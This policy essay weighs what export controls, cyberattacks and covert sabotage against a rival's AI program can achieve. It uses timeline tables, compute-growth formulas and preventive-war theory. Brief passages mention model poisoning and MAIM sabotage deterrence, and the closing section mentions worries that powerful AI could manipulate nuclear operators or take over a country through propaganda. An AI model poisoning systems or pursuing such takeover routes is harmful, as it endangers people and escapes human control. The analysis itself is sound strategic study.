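# What Slowing a Rival's AI Program Buys Without Stopping It

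## Delay, lead and preventive war: the terms of the question

A state that fears a rival's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has options between doing nothing and going to war. It can refuse to sell the rival the chips that AI systems run on, hack its computers, or plant saboteurs in its program. Since the usual objection is that a rich and determined state will get there anyway, only later, the question is what the delay is worth. A year's delay might secure a lasting lead, give engineers time to make their own systems safe, or serve as something to trade in negotiations, but it might also be worth very little. A lead that comes from delay also tends to run out, which raises the older question, from the study of war, of whether a state that sees its advantage shrinking does better to fight while it is still ahead.

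The United States and China are the main case. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips going into data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the same day, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding, a brief hug and no settlement on AI chips or export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2, divides the American debate into two camps. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and many "tech hawks" think the United States has a short window to use its advantage in computing power. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia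 and his allies think tighter controls would only push China to build its own chips sooner. Chinese models trail American ones by months; *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

### Measures short of war

A measure short of war is an act meant to slow a rival's program without open war. It can run alongside ordinary diplomacy. Two months before the November rule, the same two presidents had agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. The main kinds are these:

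- Export controls forbid or license the sale of chips, and of the machines that make chips. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explained to the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025 why he cares most about hardware: a buyer with enough chips can make model after model, and a buyer with the factory equipment is better placed still.
- Limits on remote access stop a rival from renting what it may not buy. Until November 2026 Chinese developers could rent American computing power in overseas data centers. Amodei worried less about renting than about selling, because the owner can cut off a tenant at once, although a model that the tenant has already trained stays trained.
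- Limits on distillation protect the models themselves. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers can monitor for it, and some hide the step-by-step reasoning that their models write out, which leaves less to copy.
- Cyberattacks can go after a rival's data centers or a training run, the long computation that produces a model.
- Covert sabotage covers tampering that the victim may not notice, or may not be able to pin on anyone. One form is model poisoning, in which the saboteur corrupts a model or its training data.

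Export controls are public policy that the target can read, whereas sabotage works partly through the threat of more sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a theory of deterrence on that threat, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under this theory, a state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating acts of sabotage, including cyberattacks, model poisoning and, in more extreme cases, the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains.

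The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), draws the line between war and the lesser measures on that ladder at military force. Covert action, arms building and alliances can all hold off a rival's rise, but he counts only forceful military responses as preventive war. A missile strike on a data center would therefore be on the war side of that line, as what Levy calls a limited preventive strike, and it could grow into a full war if the target hit back. Cyberattacks are harder to place. A quiet intrusion that ruins a training run is plainly short of war, but people living near a power station might see a cyberattack that burned it down as an act of war.

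China could use some of these measures against the United States. A state can only withhold goods that the other side needs, which gives Washington the advantage in chips, but either state can use hacking and sabotage without controlling such goods. Influence campaigns may be another route. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote in a policy brief (FDD (2026)) that in 2022 China ran covert accounts posing as Texans to stir up opposition to rare-earth processing plants. OpenAI has since alleged a Chinese effort to hobble the American AI industry, and Republican members of Congress have asked for investigations into whether China is feeding local resistance to data centers. Those requests are based on suspicion, not findings. If the suspicions are correct, protests that hold up a data center for a year would be a way for China to delay the leader, as ruining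 a training run would be.

American complaints about China often conflate speeding up China's AI program with slowing down the American one. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood 2026), an advocacy group's paper, lists distillation, theft and sabotage as parts of a single campaign. Distillation and theft do the first, and only sabotage does the second. All three shrink the American lead, but a defense against one may do nothing against the others.

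### Delay, lead and the calendar

Delay is how much later the rival reaches a given capability because of measures to slow its program. Lead is the time between the leader reaching that capability and the rival reaching it. A third quantity, the date on which anyone first has the capability, is easy to overlook but may matter most for safety.

Suppose the capability is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most tasks. Without interference, the leader would reach it in month 24 and the rival in month 30, a lead of 6 months. If the leader's measures delay the rival by 12 months, the rival reaches it in month 42 and the lead grows to 18 months. The first AGI still appears in month 24, because slowing the rival doesn't change when the leader reaches AGI.

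That date moves only if the leader slows down as well. If the leader spends 10 months on safety work and arrives in month 34, it is still 8 months ahead, which is more than it had at the start. The scheme appeals to people who worry about both China and AI because the rival's delay gives the leader time for safety work without losing its lead.

The rival can make the same calculation and retaliate. If it delays the leader by 12 months, and the leader has taken no time for safety, the two arrive in months 36 and 42 and the lead is back to 6 months. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the general point that both sides slow down when each threatens to sabotage the other. The exchange gains nothing for a government that wants to win, but it gains a full year for someone who wants the world to have longer to prepare.

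| Case | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | month 24 | month 30 | 6 months |
| Leader delays rival by 12 months | month 24 | month 42 | 18 months |
| Leader also spends 10 months on safety | month 34 | month 42 | 8 months |
| Each delays the other by 12 months, no safety pause | month 36 | month 42 | 6 months |
| Each delays the other, and the leader also takes its safety pause | month 46 | month 42 | 4 months behind |

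The last row is awkward because a leader that plans to use its lead to work on safety is betting that nobody will take that lead away while it does so.

Real delays will not add up this neatly. A rival that is 12 months late to one capability may be 3 months late to the next, for instance because it found a good way to distill the leader's models. AI also advances more in some months than in others. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. If that continues, an 8-month lead late in the race could be a wider gap in ability than an 18-month lead was early on.

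*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a CNAS think-tank study of how AGI might change the contest between the two countries, adds two complications. AGI may not arrive as a single event that outsiders can observe, in which case neither side could be confident that month 24 had come. And a state that has AGI still has to turn it into wealth or military strength, which can be slow and sometimes fails. A lead in months is therefore different from a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in power so large that rivals cannot successfully resist. Whether a lead in months can become a decisive strategic advantage is one of the main disputes in this subject. CNAS also takes seriously the possibility that China reaches AGI first, and advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if that happens. In the example, either country could be the "leader" or the "rival."

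### Preventive war and the commitment problem

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. Levy sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". The state fears that its rival will grow stronger, demand more, and either get it or fight on better terms. Preemption, by contrast, is a response to an attack that seems imminent. In 1914, on Levy's account, German military leaders were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a two-front war against Russia and France.

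States often have a motive for preventive war and do not act on it. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear program or, later, the Chinese one, although Hendrycks and colleagues note that it seriously considered crippling the Chinese program in the early 1960s. Levy knows of no war for which the preventive motive was enough on its own, so it is better to treat that motive as one of several pressures toward war.

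In theory, the two sides should be able to avoid such a war by making a deal, since fighting harms both. The rising state could promise to leave things as they are once it is strong, and the declining state could agree to leave it alone. But the rising state would have to keep its promise when it no longer had much reason to. Even if its leaders are sincere today, they cannot bind their successors or even themselves, and the declining state knows this before it signs. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. Levy cites James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) for the formal work on the problem, which treats it as one of only two or three ways rational states end up at war.

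Law can solve this problem between companies. Amodei pointed out to ChinaTalk that one law can bind all the Western AI developers, so each can count on the others to follow it. No such law binds the United States and China. Suppose one of them were about to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, and promised never to use it to coerce the other. Even if the promise were honest, it would be very hard to rely on. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines this problem mostly from the American side, and draws on international relations theory to identify steps that a state with powerful AI could take to reassure its competitors.

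A state that cannot rely on a promise about its rival's future behavior can still use measures short of war to delay the rival's program for a while. Levy argues that a military strike may gain too little time to justify the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. His doubt applies in part to these measures too, but a license rule or malicious code costs far less than an air raid, so a much shorter delay could be worth having.

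### What delay might buy

People who want to slow a rival disagree about what a delay would achieve. Some hope for a lasting lead. They can accept that the rival will catch up on today's technology, because they think the leader will by then have passed some point of no return. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but that this was almost irrelevant because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. Rhodium Group identifies the assumption behind this view, which is that AI systems that build their own successors without human help will give the frontrunner a decisive lead. In that case, a few months at the right moment could settle the contest, but if the effects of such systems spread out over years, the same delay would only keep the leader a few months ahead.

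Others would use the time for safety work. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei imagined an America two years ahead that used six months of its lead to make its own systems safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that an extra year or two of alignment work, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger. As in the month-24 example, the leader has to delay its own program to get that extra time, and slowing China would let it do so while staying ahead.

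Delay might also give a state bargaining leverage, since a state that can keep slowing its rival can offer to stop. Rhodium describes the camp around Huang as also betting on leverage, but from selling chips, because a China that runs on American computing power would have something to lose. Anyone who counts on leverage from delay has to explain why withholding chips produces more of it than supplying them.

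Another view is that delay achieves little and can backfire. Chinese analysts quoted in Tao's (2026) article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, expect tighter controls to restrict access to advanced computing power to some extent, while demand for cheap AI services could hasten the move to Chinese chips. If both happen, the controls will work for a time and then lose their effect. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the effort to slow China could also trigger a conflict and disrupt progress towards global rules on AI safety.

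Suppose the measures work but the rival is determined, meaning that it keeps pursuing AGI and pays to replace what it loses. It still reaches AGI in month 42. The leader can foresee this well in advance, and as the date approaches it becomes Levy's declining state, with an advantage now and a worse position later. It could try another round of delay, seek a settlement, accept a rival with equal power, or attack. The rival faces a similar calculation with an earlier deadline, because the leader reaches AGI in month 24. Every month that the measures add to the lead is another month in which the leader alone would have AGI, which gives the rival more reason to act before that deadline.

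Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a state is unlikely to go to war either to preserve a monopoly on AGI or to prevent one, but that war to preserve a monopoly is the more likely of the two. In the example, the leader holds such a monopoly from month 24 to month 42.

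## Why measures short of war delay a determined rival but do not stop it

An AI program needs chips, money, people and know-how, and a foreign state can take away only some of these, mostly for a while. A state that loses chips can buy or build more, and in the meantime it can move its remaining chips to its best project. Its researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing power (compute), and interference can't erase what they have already learned. If the state keeps funding the program, interference delays AGI or superintelligence but doesn't prevent it. *Against racing to AGI* argues that sabotage under MAIM could slow progress for a time but probably couldn't stop it permanently, because algorithms and hardware also improve outside the big data centers that a saboteur might hit.

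How long the delay lasts depends on how fast each of these things happens.

### Replacing and regrouping the chips

The world's computing capacity for AI grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by the research group Epoch AI. At that pace, new chips soon outnumber old ones. If a state's stock of chips grows at the same rate and it loses 90 percent of them at once, but its orders for new chips still arrive as planned, the stock returns to its old size in about eight months. After two years, the state has 87 percent of the chips it would otherwise have had and is less than two months behind its original schedule.

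Now suppose a state keeps its existing chips but 90 percent of its new supply never arrives. At first it is far better off than the state that lost nearly all its chips, but it falls behind that state after about nine months. After two years, it has only 23 percent of the chips it would have had with its full supply.

| Stock of chips (start = 1) | No interference | One-time loss of 90% of the stock | Loss of 90% of new supply |
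|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| After 1 year | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| After 2 years | 6.8 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| After 3 years | 17.6 | 16.7 | 2.7 |

The example assumes that one country's stock grows at the same rate as the world's, and that the blow does not affect its suppliers or investors. It also assumes that fast growth continues, though Epoch AI sees some signs, not yet statistically significant, that growth is slowing. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, recovery would take about 19 months instead of 8.

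Cutting a developer's chips by 90 percent slows its progress by less than 90 percent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower in AI and assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute. Under that assumption, a developer left with a tenth of its research compute still moves at about a third of its old speed.

A government can reduce the loss further by changing who uses the chips. In Gan's baseline, the leading developer uses half of its compute to make models more capable, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent to serve customers. Cutting off the customers would nearly double its research compute. The government could also give the developer other companies' chips. If the developer owns a quarter of the country's chips and the country loses half of its total, giving the developer nine tenths of the remainder would leave it with 45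 percent of the original national stock, nearly twice what it had before the loss.

Export controls can prompt this response without any attack. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from a Washington think tank, predicts that China will pool its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese lab can come close to the American ones. Pooling leaves fewer chips for the other labs and for customers. It also works only once, because a state that has already put most of its chips into one project has few left to regroup after the next loss.

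### Better algorithms, and knowledge that stays

Algorithmic progress steadily lowers the number of chips that a rival needs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute required for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A developer with a tenth of the compute that some capability requires today would need just over two years of better algorithms to make up the difference at the low end of that range, and less than seven months at the high end.

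Barnett (2025) concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, even though researchers need compute to test new ideas. His paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogs 36 innovations used in two open model families, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. All 36 concern pretraining, the main phase of training a language model. For each one, he estimated the compute used in the original paper's experiments. About half would still have been possible for researchers limited to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or to the total computation used to train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019.

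That conclusion may be out of date. The catalog leaves out failed experiments, secret work inside the leading companies, and all work on models after pretraining. The computation used to develop a typical innovation was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projected that by 2028 the median innovation would involve hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Since then, AI systems have taken over part of the research, and they run on the same scarce chips. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured by what it would cost an outside customer, had recently been doubling about every month. A chip shortage therefore now also limits part of a lab's research labor, which was much less true when people invented most of the 36 techniques in the catalog.

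Knowledge that a rival already has is harder to take away than chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He rates the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, but algorithmic progress and the creation of dangerous models as "almost impossible". Models are easy to copy. The best open ones take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a model that took 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful. Attacking a data center after training ends may therefore be too late to matter much.

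The rival also learns from the leader. In Gan's model, the follower closes about 11 percent of the capability gap each month by absorbing the leader's discoveries, which he calls diffusion. A wider gap leaves more to absorb, so a measure that sets the follower back also speeds up diffusion. With his starting values, a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. Halving its own research would initially slow it by only about 9 percent, while halving diffusion would slow it by about 41 percent.

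Gan derived the 81 percent from his assumptions that the follower starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped, rather than measuring it. If the true share is anywhere near that high, the leader may delay its rival more by guarding its own discoveries than by withholding chips. Diffusion can bring a follower only up to the leader's level.

### How long would an attack on compute delay AI?

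In 2026 a researcher modeled how far destroying compute would set back American or Chinese progress toward superintelligence. The model covers military strikes, which go well beyond measures short of war, but it is the most direct attempt to quantify the argument.

The model's target is a level of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. An algorithm that halves the computation needed for a given result doubles the effective compute of every chip. The researcher combined a forecast of global chip growth with estimates of each country's share. China's share of the world's compute starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack, assuming the United States will have partly shut off China's legal imports, smuggling and remote rental. The researcher also used a model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting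 group, in which more compute leads to faster improvement in algorithms. An attack removes compute from this forecast, and the delay is the extra time the victim then needs to reach the target.

Overall, the delay comes to roughly one to five years. The scenarios differ greatly in what they achieve:

- A one-time loss of 50 to 90 percent of existing compute has very little effect on the timeline. New supply washes most of the damage out, for the reason that the table above illustrates.
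- Cutting chip production causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. It works best early. By the time very capable models exist, the victim has already installed most of the chips it needs, and cutting production gains the attacker much less.
- Doing both at once adds little to the peak delay, but the attack remains effective until later in the race. A victim that has lost its stock depends more on the production it has also lost.
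- Continuing to destroy 90 percent of new compute every month, after an initial loss of 90 percent, is much more effective than any single attack. It would also mean a long war.

No scenario produced a delay of more than three years from an attack in the last year before superintelligence. The longest delays would come from earlier attacks, when a government has the least evidence that superintelligence is coming.

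A rival government can undo much of even these delays by concentrating compute in its leading company. In the model, the government gives that company nine tenths of its surviving and future compute, and the company uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on stock and production. After some of the lighter attacks, the leading company ends up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime, so the attack speeds up the rival's leading project.

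The three-year limit assumes that AI systems will greatly speed up their own development. If software improved more slowly, losing chips would probably cause a longer delay. Gan also takes his six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so the two models are not independent evidence about the pace of AI. The compute-denial analysis also argues that time won by force would be poorly suited to safety work, because the victim would hide its projects and put soldiers or spies in charge of them.

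China would have to destroy far more compute than the United States would to achieve a similar effect. China also relies on imported chips, both legal and smuggled, so an attack on the American chip supply would damage its own.

### From military strikes to export controls

Bombing gains at most a few years, but the compute-denial model doesn't imply that milder measures gain less. The least effective attack in the model destroys existing chips, which export controls don't do. Controls limit new supply month after month, and a state can begin them years before it would consider an attack, when lost supply sets the rival back most. Anthropic, which favors controls and competes with Chinese labs, credits them with part of the democracies' lead in compute. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, built on the company's own chips, had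 7 percent of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

But holding down supply, even permanently, still produces only a limited delay as long as the rival's compute keeps growing. Suppose that controls keep the rival's effective compute at a constant fraction *f* of what it would otherwise have been, and that effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year. Then:

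delay in years = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*)

If only chips are counted, with *f* at one tenth and *g* at 2.6, the delay is 2.4 years. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, *g* rises to 7.8 and the delay falls to 1.1 years. The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a similar rule of thumb, equating a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year, the same tenfold shortage would delay the rival by less than six months.

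In the formula, the delay does not depend on how long the controls last. After ten years of controls, the rival is still 1.1 years behind where it would have been, because its effective compute has kept growing from a lower base. To lengthen the delay, the controlling state has to tighten the controls each year. To stop the rival, it would have to prevent any growth in the rival's effective compute, which would require cutting off both new chips and new ideas.

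The formula assumes that the rival's algorithms improve as fast as they would have without controls. But if AI systems do most of the research, a rival with fewer chips will also find fewer improvements, and it could fall further behind every year. Diffusion counteracts this, since the rival can copy much of what it fails to discover. Whether the delay from controls stays fixed or grows depends largely on which effect is stronger, and nobody has good measurements of either.

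Controls may also limit a rival's use of a model more than they delay its development. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, while the United States kept a large advantage in total computing capacity. Chinese models still trail, but a state with enough chips to train one excellent model can still lack enough to run it for millions of users, or to run thousands of copies as researchers.

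The compute-denial model doesn't cover cyberattacks or covert sabotage. Many such attacks would probably resemble the one-time loss, because the victim would repair the damage, repeat the ruined training run and fix the weakness that let the attacker in. *Against racing to AGI* notes that even wars involving states with strong cyber forces have seen few cyberattacks with a very large effect, and that AI projects may come to use AI to find and fix their own flaws. Sabotage that the victim doesn't notice could do more harm, because engineers might build on corrupted results for months. The length of that delay is hard to estimate because the sabotage has to stay hidden to work.

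The model also leaves out people and, for the most part, money. Factories can replace chips within months or years, but they can't replace experienced researchers, and Barnett observes that relatively few people can advance the frontier. A country that drew these people away from its rival might cause a delay that counting chips would miss, at least until AI can do their work. The model also assumes that the victim spends whatever it takes to keep to its original schedule. Its author accepts that an attack would frighten investors and insurers, though the government might step in to replace them. The sums are large, with Anthropic alone spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. A new export rule or a run of unexplained failures can also frighten investors. For both reasons, the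 model may understate how long interference could delay a program that depends on private money.

### How determined is the rival?

In the compute-denial model, the rival keeps racing through the attack, but that determination is an assumption. Real governments can lose interest, run out of money or accept a deal, as some did with nuclear weapons. If the rival drops the project during the added time, the delay has ended the program. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that the rival will quit. A two-year delay then creates a 19 percent chance that a program which would have succeeded on the original schedule never does. Even an ordinary delay can therefore be worth more than its length suggests, provided that the rival's commitment is in doubt.

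There is some reason to doubt China's determination. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem skeptical that large language models will lead to superintelligence. A skeptical government may decline to pay for a second or third attempt. But the same skepticism could lead Chinese researchers to new designs that need less compute, which would make chip controls less effective.

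*Against racing to AGI* argued in 2025 that the two countries were not yet racing, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between labs and countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download. The US rule of November 2026 and the dispute over distillation suggest that both sides now take the contest more seriously. The paper's broader point is less dated. No state is certain to race regardless of what its rival does, but one that sees its rival racing may conclude that it has to race too.

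Measures meant to slow a rival can make it more determined. A government denied certain chips may well conclude that they are important and fund a domestic industry it would otherwise have neglected. Open measures carry more of this risk than covert ones, though a sabotage campaign that came to light might carry the most. The leader may not find out whether its measures slowed the rival or made it more determined. CSIS expects China to conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses, so a program that has gone quiet might have stalled or might be continuing in secret.

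A rival that ends its program can also restart it later. In Gan's model, both countries agree to pause the development of more capable systems, but their stocks of chips keep growing. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen level at the start of the pause, but less than 6 after two years of full compliance. A rival that had quit because it doubted that AGI was possible would have an obvious reason to start again once the leader built it, and by then it could buy better chips and copy better methods than it had when it quit.

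## The view that delay buys a lasting lead

Chip controls and sabotage may delay a determined rival by only a year or two. People who hope for a lasting lead think that could be enough, because they expect AI to take over the work of improving AI. Better systems would do research faster and produce still better systems, so whoever got there first would keep extending its lead, and even a one-year delay could decide the contest permanently.

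### The case for a lasting lead

Dario Amodei has made this case in several essays. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025, he expected AI that beats almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He argued that there would be two AI powers if China could get that many, and that otherwise the United States and its allies would be alone at the frontier for a while. Since AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He called this a possibility, and wrote that it was unclear whether the United States and its allies would stay alone at the frontier. He also didn't think parity was safe, because even with equal AI, China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses, and with its industrial base it might then pull ahead in everything.

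A year later the feedback had become central to Amodei's argument. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) warns of a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI helps to build the next and the leader becomes hard to catch. Excerpts posted by Lockwood include Amodei's estimate that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. Because of that timing, Amodei cares a great deal about China's chip shortage, even though he expects China to overcome it eventually.

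Amodei also has a plan for using the lead, which he calls the "entente strategy". *On War* (Ye, 2024), a student paper on the AI arms race, quotes his *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which a US-led coalition gains "a clear advantage on powerful AI" and with it "robust military superiority". *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes that members share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other, deny them to adversaries and defend one another. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and staying out would become steadily less attractive. Amodei thinks the stakes justify this, since a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security interests, whatever one's politics.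 For the strategy to work, the coalition would at least have to be able to control the AI it built.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop chip smuggling, remote access and distillation. It argues that an advantage in chips compounds, because more experiments yield better algorithms and then better models, which help find the next improvements. Anthropic cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector under tighter controls. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, America would do research 3.3 times as fast.

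Anthropic nevertheless rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage. This is a more modest claim than saying the leader will pass a point of no return, since the lead lasts only as long as someone keeps defending it.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further, arguing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have "a decisive military advantage". According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI roughly a year later, which would speed up all of science and technology. On that timetable, when the leader reached superintelligence, a rival 6 months behind would already have AGI, while a rival 18 months behind would still be 6 months away from it.

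### How fast a lead grows or shrinks

A lead in months says little about the size of an advantage until one knows how fast AI is improving. Suppose the rival follows the leader's path *L* years later, and effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year. Then:

leader's advantage in effective compute = *g*^*L*

The table shows the result for a 6-month lead and for an 18-month lead, the lead the leader had in the first section's example after delaying its rival by a year.

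| Growth in effective compute per year | 6-month lead | 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold advantage | 32-fold |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 32-fold | about 32,000-fold |

The top row is close to the 7.8-fold growth from combining more chips with the low estimate for better algorithms. The other rows describe a world in which AI does much of its own research.

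These multiples exaggerate the difference in ability. To illustrate how AI improves with scale, Amodei imagined that a model costing $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. If effective compute works the same way, every tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points. A six-month lead is then worth 10 points when effective compute grows 10-fold a year and 30 points when it grows 1,000-fold, so the gap in ability triples while the advantage in compute becomes ten times as large.

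Faster growth also doesn't make the advantage last. In the example, the leader reaches AGI in month 24. Suppose AGI raises growth from 10-fold a year to 1,000-fold, but only for a year before some bottleneck returns it to 10-fold. If the rival reaches AGI in month 30, the leader's advantage grows from 3.2-fold in month 24 to 32-fold in month 30, and stays there until the leader's surge ends in month 36. The rival's surge continues until month 42, by which time the advantage has fallen back to 3.2-fold.

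If the leader delays the rival's surge until month 42, the leader's own surge ends before the rival's begins. The leader's advantage then peaks at about 3,200-fold between months 36 and 42, but falls back to 32-fold by month 54. To gain something permanent from this temporarily larger advantage, the leader has to use it to change the contest, perhaps by disarming the rival or by drawing most of the world into a coalition like Amodei's. A leader that just keeps doing research ends up 18 months ahead, as it was before the surge.

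The lead itself grows only if the leader keeps improving faster than the rival does at the same stage, for instance because it has more chips to run its AI researchers on. If imitation closes 5 percent of the gap each month and nothing else changes the gap, a 12-month lead shrinks to about 6.5 months after a year. At the 11 percent in Gan's model, it shrinks to 3 months. A difference of a few percentage points a month determines whether a temporary delay has permanent effects. If feedback widens the gap by 8 percent a month while imitation closes 5 percent, the 12-month lead grows to about 17 months after a year. If feedback adds only 3 percent, the lead falls to a little over 9 months.

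### How much research AI now does

AI now does a good deal of the work of building AI. Amodei says that four years ago models could hardly write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code the big AI companies use. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling every month.

Research involves choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results, as well as writing code. Anthropic expects models to do more and more of the research itself, and so to help build their own successors.

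The feedback has begun and is strengthening quickly, but that doesn't settle whether it will run away. Even when AI does much of the work, the rest still takes time and limits the overall speed. If AI did half of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go only twice as fast. To make it go ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 percent instantly. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, would apply to a lab that had brilliant AI researchers but had to wait weeks for each training run.

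Runaway growth also requires that each round of improvement make the next one bigger. Suppose the first round speeds up research by 10 percent. If each later round adds four fifths of what the previous one added, because the easy ideas are running out, the total gain levels off at about 50 percent. If each round adds a fifth more than the last, the gains keep growing until something such as a shortage of chips stops them. Neither the share of code that AI writes nor the growing use of coding agents shows which pattern AI research follows.

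### Can a technical lead become power?

Even a country with a huge lead in AI may be unable to dominate a rival with nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a theorist of the commitment problem, makes this objection in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, so he means the argument to hold even if the most dramatic forecasts come true.

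Fearon, following Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before them, a small country needed a powerful ally to survive against a determined great power. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and America's much larger arsenal hasn't enabled Washington to make it give them up. Fearon compares earlier great-power conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tended to win. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, where each side bids by running a risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more may outbid the stronger one. AGI would make a country stronger, which helps more in the wrestling match than in the auction.

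To escape this situation, the leader would need either a strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defense. The strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon doubts that even a superb AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The target could also add decoys or station missile submarines in a large lake. A cyberattack on its command systems would probably disable them only temporarily. Fearon thinks a perfect defense is even less likely, because a rival whose missiles could no longer get through might smuggle in a bomb, as traffickers smuggle drugs. AI that could control minds on a mass scale would change this, but he regards that as fanciful.

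If Fearon is right, the rival keeps its nuclear deterrent and can continue building its own AI under its protection, even during the months when the leader's advantage is greatest. The leader could then make its lead permanent only by means that the rival would tolerate.

Amodei is less confident in deterrence. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he worries that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He also suggests that surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. On the first set of worries, Fearon argues that the defender would adapt, for example by cutting its nuclear systems off from outside networks more strictly. He has less of an answer to a slow takeover, though he expects AI propaganda to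 produce more distrust and division rather than mass obedience. Amodei concedes that these attacks may not be feasible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

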